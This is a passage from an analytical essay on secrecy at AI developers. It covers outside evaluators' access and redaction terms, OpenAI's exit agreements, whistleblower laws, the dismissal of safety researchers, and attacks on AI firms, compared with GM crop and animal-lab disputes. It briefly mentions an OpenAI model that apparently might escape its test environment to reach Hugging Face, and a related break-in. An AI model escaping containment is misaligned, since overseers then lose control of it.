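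The rules on publication are better than the rules on access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz was glad the programme existed and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners, but he thought the programme did not meet Altman's pledge and that Goodfire's part looked much like contract work.

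Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that will give independent findings to both the company and the public. Starting with a narrow pilot is reasonable, but New York Assemblymember Alex Bores told his followers that OpenAI had also tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, according to Axios. If assessments remain voluntary, a developer can end or narrow them when the results become uncomfortable.

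### What an evaluator can tell the public

METR had gathered private information from developers before the September pledges. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and answered questions about its monitoring and pace of progress. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose.

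In November METR published a closer study of one company, based on about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. METR had begun this work under an earlier arrangement, separate from the pledge. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it attributed much of the acceleration to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared the public version of the company's August report with the private one. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It also found that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating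 AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

This is good evidence that access matters, since a reader who had only the public report would have formed a milder view. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but it couldn't publish its more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

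Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends them by saying that the information is commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, which would increase the danger that worries METR. MIRI stopped publishing in 2018 partly because of a similar fear. The argument is stronger for Anthropic, whose methods evidently work, but Anthropic also had a stronger commercial motive because it was about to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted.

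The redactions matter less for cooperation than for public scrutiny. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an evaluator helps rivals hold back because each learns sooner if the other has sped up. OpenAI can learn that Anthropic has sped up without knowing how, and METR published a rough figure for the speedup. OpenAI might equally respond by hurrying, as it would in the models where rivals can't slow down in return. METR now works inside both companies, so it could in principle report whether both had slowed down without telling either how the other works. For now, though, its access at OpenAI covers one large training run and, if a preliminary agreement holds, the company's monitoring.

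## Leaks, sabotage and violence against AI developers

METR and the other embedded evaluators see a developer's secrets with its permission. Other people obtain secrets without permission, and a few have threatened or attacked the companies. Critics of secrecy expect concealment to encourage all of this, but the acts differ so much that each needs its own evidence. Whistleblowing is lawful if a statute protects the report. Leaking means passing on confidential material against the company's rules. Unauthorised access means getting into a system or room without permission, and sabotage means deliberately damaging equipment or research. A company and a former employee may describe the same conversation as a leak and as a warning, and which is right often depends on the law.

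### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a restrictive exit agreement. According to her description, quoted by Willison, it banned them for life from criticising the company and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all the equity they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later argued against training AGI in secret, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

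Altman replied that the company had never used the threat and that he hadn't known about the clause, Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. But some of the documents that let OpenAI take back equity reportedly carried his signature. This doesn't prove that he knew, since a chief executive can sign a document without studying every clause. Gizmodo reported that some employees had only a week to decide. After about a week of bad publicity, OpenAI began releasing most former employees from the ban. *OpenAI Fallout* quotes a memo in which OpenAI promised them that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would.

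In Pozen's terms the agreement was meant to be a deep secret, since a former employee couldn't even explain why they were silent. It hid no tool or research finding that might have frightened anyone, so the anger was about the silence and the financial threat behind it. This is one of the few AI cases in which anger at secrecy isn't mixed with fear of a dangerous capability. The anger led to publicity and a change of policy, and nobody attacked the company over it.

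In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They disclosed no secrets in it, but complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks that worried the signatories weren't illegal. The signatories asked companies not to retaliate against staff who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

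### What a whistleblower may say, and to whom

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), passed in September, protects employees of frontier developers who work on serious safety risks from being punished by their employer for reporting certain dangers. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

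Employees often can't prove why a company dismissed them. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Under California's law, once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge considering a temporary order must also take account of the chilling effect on the employee's colleagues.

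The law keeps most of what whistleblowers say away from the public. From 2027, the attorney general will produce an annual summary of the reports, but must leave out trade secrets and anything that would identify the employee. This is a sensible compromise between deep secrecy and publication, because it informs officials who can act on a warning without informing criminals or competitors. It should also reduce the temptation to leak if Pozen is right that insiders turn to the press when they see no other remedy, though there is no evidence yet on whether it does.

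Sayidali and colleagues think California's threshold for a catastrophic risk is too high. They prefer a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, which would protect reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. They give the example of an employee who warned the government that an OpenAI model might escape its test environment and reach Hugging Face. Existing federal law might not have protected that employee. Grassley tried to speed up his bill in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would also cover contractors and former employees.

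### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni wrote that the company had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports.

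OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that its investigation had found more than their letter described. It gave no details. Employers often have good legal reasons to keep a dismissal confidential, but outsiders could not tell whether the company had fired the three for mishandling information or for raising concerns.

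Even if the researchers' account is right, California's protection for safety staff might not have helped them, because its list of people who may receive a report does not include outside evaluators. A developer can therefore invite METR to evaluate its models and still discipline an employee for telling METR too much, if it can show that the employee went beyond their instructions.

Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month. The three researchers also feared that their former colleagues would speak less freely. That is harder to check, but OpenAI's control over whom Apollo may interview gives this fear some support.

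*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of October, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to continue the company's pause on its models until independent oversight existed. The dispute over confidentiality had become an argument for outside control, which OpenAI presumably did not want.

### Intruders and eavesdroppers

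Some people seek a developer's secrets for reasons other than warning the public. On 21 April 2026, two weeks after announcing Project Glasswing, Anthropic said it was investigating a report that unauthorised users had accessed a version of Mythos, according to the Miami Herald. Restricted access makes this kind of intrusion more attractive and probably easier. The announcement revealed that a powerful model existed, and each of the roughly 50 organisations that could use it was another possible way in. Keeping the model's existence secret would have attracted fewer intruders, but only until the secret got out.

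In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing an audio recorder in the company's offices (US Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI said it had no sign that he had taken customer data, source code or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Attorney General Todd Blanche called the case an attempt to steal sensitive communications and a threat to national security. The charge is unproven, and the criminal complaint does not state what the engineer wanted to do with the recordings (The Times of Israel, *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room*, 2026).

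If the allegation is true, secrecy contributed to the crime only by making conversations at OpenAI worth recording, since rivals couldn't hear them otherwise. Publishing everything would remove that incentive by giving away the information the thief wanted, so a case like this is a reason for better security and little help in deciding how much a developer should disclose.

Nobody in either case claimed to be protesting against secrecy. Two of Anthropic's largest leaks, the draft about Mythos and the Claude Code source, resulted from its own mistakes. The evidence that concealment causes leaks is therefore strongest for employees with moral objections or grievances, and weak for everyone else.

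### Violence and threats

The most serious reported attack on an AI developer happened on 10 April 2026. Prosecutors allege that a 20-year-old man travelled from Texas to San Francisco to kill Altman and threw a Molotov cocktail at his home, which set fire to an outside gate. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors and said he had come to burn the building and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. He has pleaded not guilty to federal and state charges, including attempted murder.

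Police found a document on him, "Your Last Warning", in which he opposed AI and advocated killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors, according to the US Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). One heading referred to "our impending extinction", as quoted in Henrys's *Man charged with attempted murder after Molotov cocktail thrown at home* (2026). Two years earlier, he had been active on an online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack, according to FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*.

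In the published excerpts, he writes about extinction and never mentions concealment. The full document isn't public, so the rest could include a complaint about secrecy, but nothing released so far suggests that more openness from OpenAI would have deterred him. AI developers openly discuss the danger that apparently frightened him. After the attack, Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, while asking people to calm their rhetoric.

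His lawyer's explanation is that he was suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). If the lawyer is right, the defendant's written reasons are even weaker evidence of what provokes attacks in general. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* reports that San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, has rejected the suggestion that Altman's wealth influenced the case and said she would treat an attempt on any resident's life as seriously.

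Two reported threats are even weaker evidence. In November 2025 OpenAI temporarily locked down its San Francisco office after a man threatened violence against it, according to HNGN's *Man Charged With Attempted Arson and Murder After Throwing Incendiary Device* (2026), which gives no motive. A year later a man in South Korea told Claude he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. He told the police he had been joking and was frustrated with the chatbot's answers, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'*. Officers found no explosives.

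Of these cases, the attempt to burn OpenAI's headquarters also comes closest to sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts sabotage between states, which would have a quite different motive.

Threats can make a company more secretive. Krištopaitytė (2026) claimed in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that Anthropic was building a system to follow anti-AI activism, at a time when 52 percent of Americans were worried about AI. Anthropic would have a legitimate interest in spotting someone who planned an attack. But if the claim is accurate, peaceful critics would want to know whether the system also covered them, and refusing to tell them would give them a new reason for distrust.

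### Crop trials with public addresses

There are too few AI cases to show whether secrecy makes attacks more or less likely. Two older disputes offer more evidence because they lasted longer and involved many more attacks. One was over genetically modified crops in Europe. Researchers could not hide where they tested the crops, because a 2001 European Union directive requires governments to record the location of each trial in a public register. In 2009 the European Court of Justice ruled, in a French case, that fear of public disorder did not justify withholding a location.

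Opponents used the registers to find the fields. In 2012 the French biologist Marcel Kuntz counted about 80 acts of vandalism against trials by universities and public institutes, mostly in France, Germany, Britain and Switzerland. A Swiss team led by the political scientist Thomas Bernauer calculated that the organisers of one set of trials spent 78 cents on security for every euro they spent on research.

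The registers made the attacks much easier, but they didn't create the hostility, since the vandals objected to the crops. This is good evidence that keeping a location secret can protect people and property, but it doesn't support secrecy about the purpose, methods or results of the research, because vandals who have read a trial's safety assessment still need to know where the field is.

In 2012, campaigners announced that they would pull up experimental wheat at Rothamsted Research, an institute in England. Its scientists publicly appealed to them to talk instead. An intruder did some damage, but the trial survived. The institute also had a fence and police protection, so nobody can tell how much the scientists' openness helped.

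AI developers can apply the same distinction by withholding home addresses and details of their security while publishing their test results and their reasons for thinking a model is safe. The police say that the man accused of attacking Altman's home was carrying names and addresses of AI executives and investors, which he could use to find targets as the crop vandals had used the registers.

### Animal laboratories that went quiet

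In British animal research, secrecy mostly came after the attacks. From 1999 campaigners tried to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals. Some threatened its staff, customers and suppliers, and in 2001 attackers beat its managing director outside his home. Many universities and companies that used animals responded by saying as little as possible about that work. Their silence did not stop the campaign, because activists could still identify large laboratories and the firms that traded with them.

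The police and the courts probably did more to stop it. Parliament created new offences in 2005 to protect animal research organisations and their suppliers, and in January 2009 a court jailed seven leading campaigners against Huntingdon for between four and 11 years. Violence had already fallen a long way by May 2014, when 72 organisations signed the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research, promising to explain when, how and why they use animals and to give the public more chances to find out about it.

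The violence of the early 2000s had already subsided when universities began to describe their animal experiments and show them to visitors, so openness did not end it. But the violence did not return afterwards, which suggests that the secrecy had probably outlasted the danger that justified it. Opposition continued, because people who think the experiments are wrong have no reason to change their minds when someone explains them clearly. Campaigners have since broken into a site that breeds dogs for research.

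### Does concealment invite attack?

Judging by these cases, secrecy probably doesn't provoke violence, or at least not often. The crop vandals, the animal rights campaigners and the man accused of attacking Altman's home all objected to the work itself, as far as anyone can tell from what they did and wrote. Secrecy might still help radicalise people by letting them imagine something worse than the truth. That is plausible for AI, where outsiders can't see the most advanced systems, but no known attacker has given secrecy as a reason.

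Secrecy protects against attack when it hides something an attacker needs, such as an address or the way into a restricted model. It protects much less when the target is as conspicuous as a company headquarters. Rules that stop staff from speaking about dangers do nothing to prevent a petrol bomb attack, and secrecy can provoke a company's own employees, as OpenAI found in 2024.

The history of animal laboratories suggests that attacks can cause secrecy more readily than secrecy causes attacks. Frightened employers have good reason to remove names from websites and say less about their buildings, but they may then find it convenient to withhold other information too. AI companies can now point to a real attack. If one of them cites it as the reason for withholding a safety report, it is useful to ask whether the report would help anyone find or hurt the company's staff.
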